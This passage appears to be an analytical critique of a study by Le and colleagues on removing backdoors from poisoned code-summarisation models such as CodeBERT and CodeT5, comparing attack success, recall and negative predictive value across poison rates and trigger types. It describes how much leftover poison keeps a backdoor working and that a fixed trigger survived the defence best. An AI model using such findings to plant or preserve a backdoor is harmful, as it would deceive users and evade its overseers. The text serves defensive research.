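The next table shows the published attack success rates, averaged over the three triggers. The usual setting has ten directions, and the best setting is whichever worked best for each attack.

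| Poison rate | Number of directions that worked best | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 or more | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 3 or fewer | 66% | 11% |
| 10% | 3 or fewer | 80% | 52% |

With 1% of examples poisoned, most settings that used at least 15 directions reduced attack success to zero, while most that used fewer than ten left it at 100%. At 5%, using three directions left average attack success at 57.6% with CodeBERT and 38.6% with CodeT5. At 10%, using two directions gave the lowest averages, but they were still above 70%.

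The two-group model predicts this pattern because the poison direction ranks higher when there is more poison, and further directions then mostly add clean variation.

But the number of examples deleted per poisoned example also changed. Deleting 10% or 15% of the data removes 10 to 15 examples for each poisoned one when the poison rate is 1%, but only 1 to 1.5 when it is 10%. At the 1% rate, a rough ranking is good enough. At the 10% rate, deleting 10% of the data can remove all the poison only if the ranking is perfect, so the noise from extra directions does more harm. To isolate the effect of the poison rate, the researchers would have to keep the ratio of deleted to poisoned examples the same at every rate.

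Le and colleagues also tested whether recall (the elimination rate) predicts how well a setting protects the model. They compared it with the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the remaining examples that are clean. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the success of the defence.

| Poison rate | Recall | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.57 |
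| 10% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

Recall may matter less at high poison rates. If 10% of the data is poisoned and a method removes 80% of the poison while deleting 15% of the data, the remaining training set is still 2.4% poisoned. A poison rate of 1% was enough for every attack to succeed, and recall must exceed about 91% to bring the remaining share below that level. Raising recall from 20% to 80% may therefore have no effect on the backdoor.

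The large gap between recall and NPV is harder to explain. For a poison rate ρ and a deleted share q, the definitions give

NPV = 1 − ρ(1 − recall)/(1 − q)

At a given poison rate, only q can make the two measures rank settings differently, and q takes only two values, 10% and 15%. The rankings should therefore be very similar unless many settings have nearly the same recall. Without the individual results, it isn't clear how one correlation could be near zero and the other 0.57, so the difference between them is weak evidence for preferring NPV.

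The published NPVs also allow a comparison of three attacks at a 5% poison rate, with 15% of the data deleted. The recall values in the table come from the formula above.

| Trigger | NPV | Recall | Attack success after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 99.67% | 94% | 0% |
| Generated from a grammar | 99.69% | 95% | 4.3% |
| Fixed | 99.83% | 97% | 28.1% |

The defence left the least poison in the fixed-trigger data, but the fixed trigger still worked best. Neither measure can predict this, because the number of leftover examples needed to keep a backdoor working depends on the trigger.

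Le and colleagues also apply the outlier score to test inputs, and they count an attack as successful only if the input passes this filter and the retrained model outputs the attacker's sentence. An attack success rate of 0% could therefore mean that the retrained model no longer has the backdoor or that the filter caught every triggered input.

To choose the number of directions, a defender would first need to estimate the poison rate. Le and colleagues suggest comparing the model's test performance with published results. They measured performance with BLEU, which compares the model's descriptions with reference descriptions. For grammar-based triggers, the score rose from 17.5 without poison to 18.0, 21.5 and 25.6 at the three poison rates, because the model could reproduce the attacker's fixed sentence exactly. An unusually high score would suggest a high poison rate, so the defender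 would use few directions. But this works only if the test data contain about as much poison as the training data. On clean test data, the poisoned models scored between 16.9 and 17.4, slightly below the clean model.
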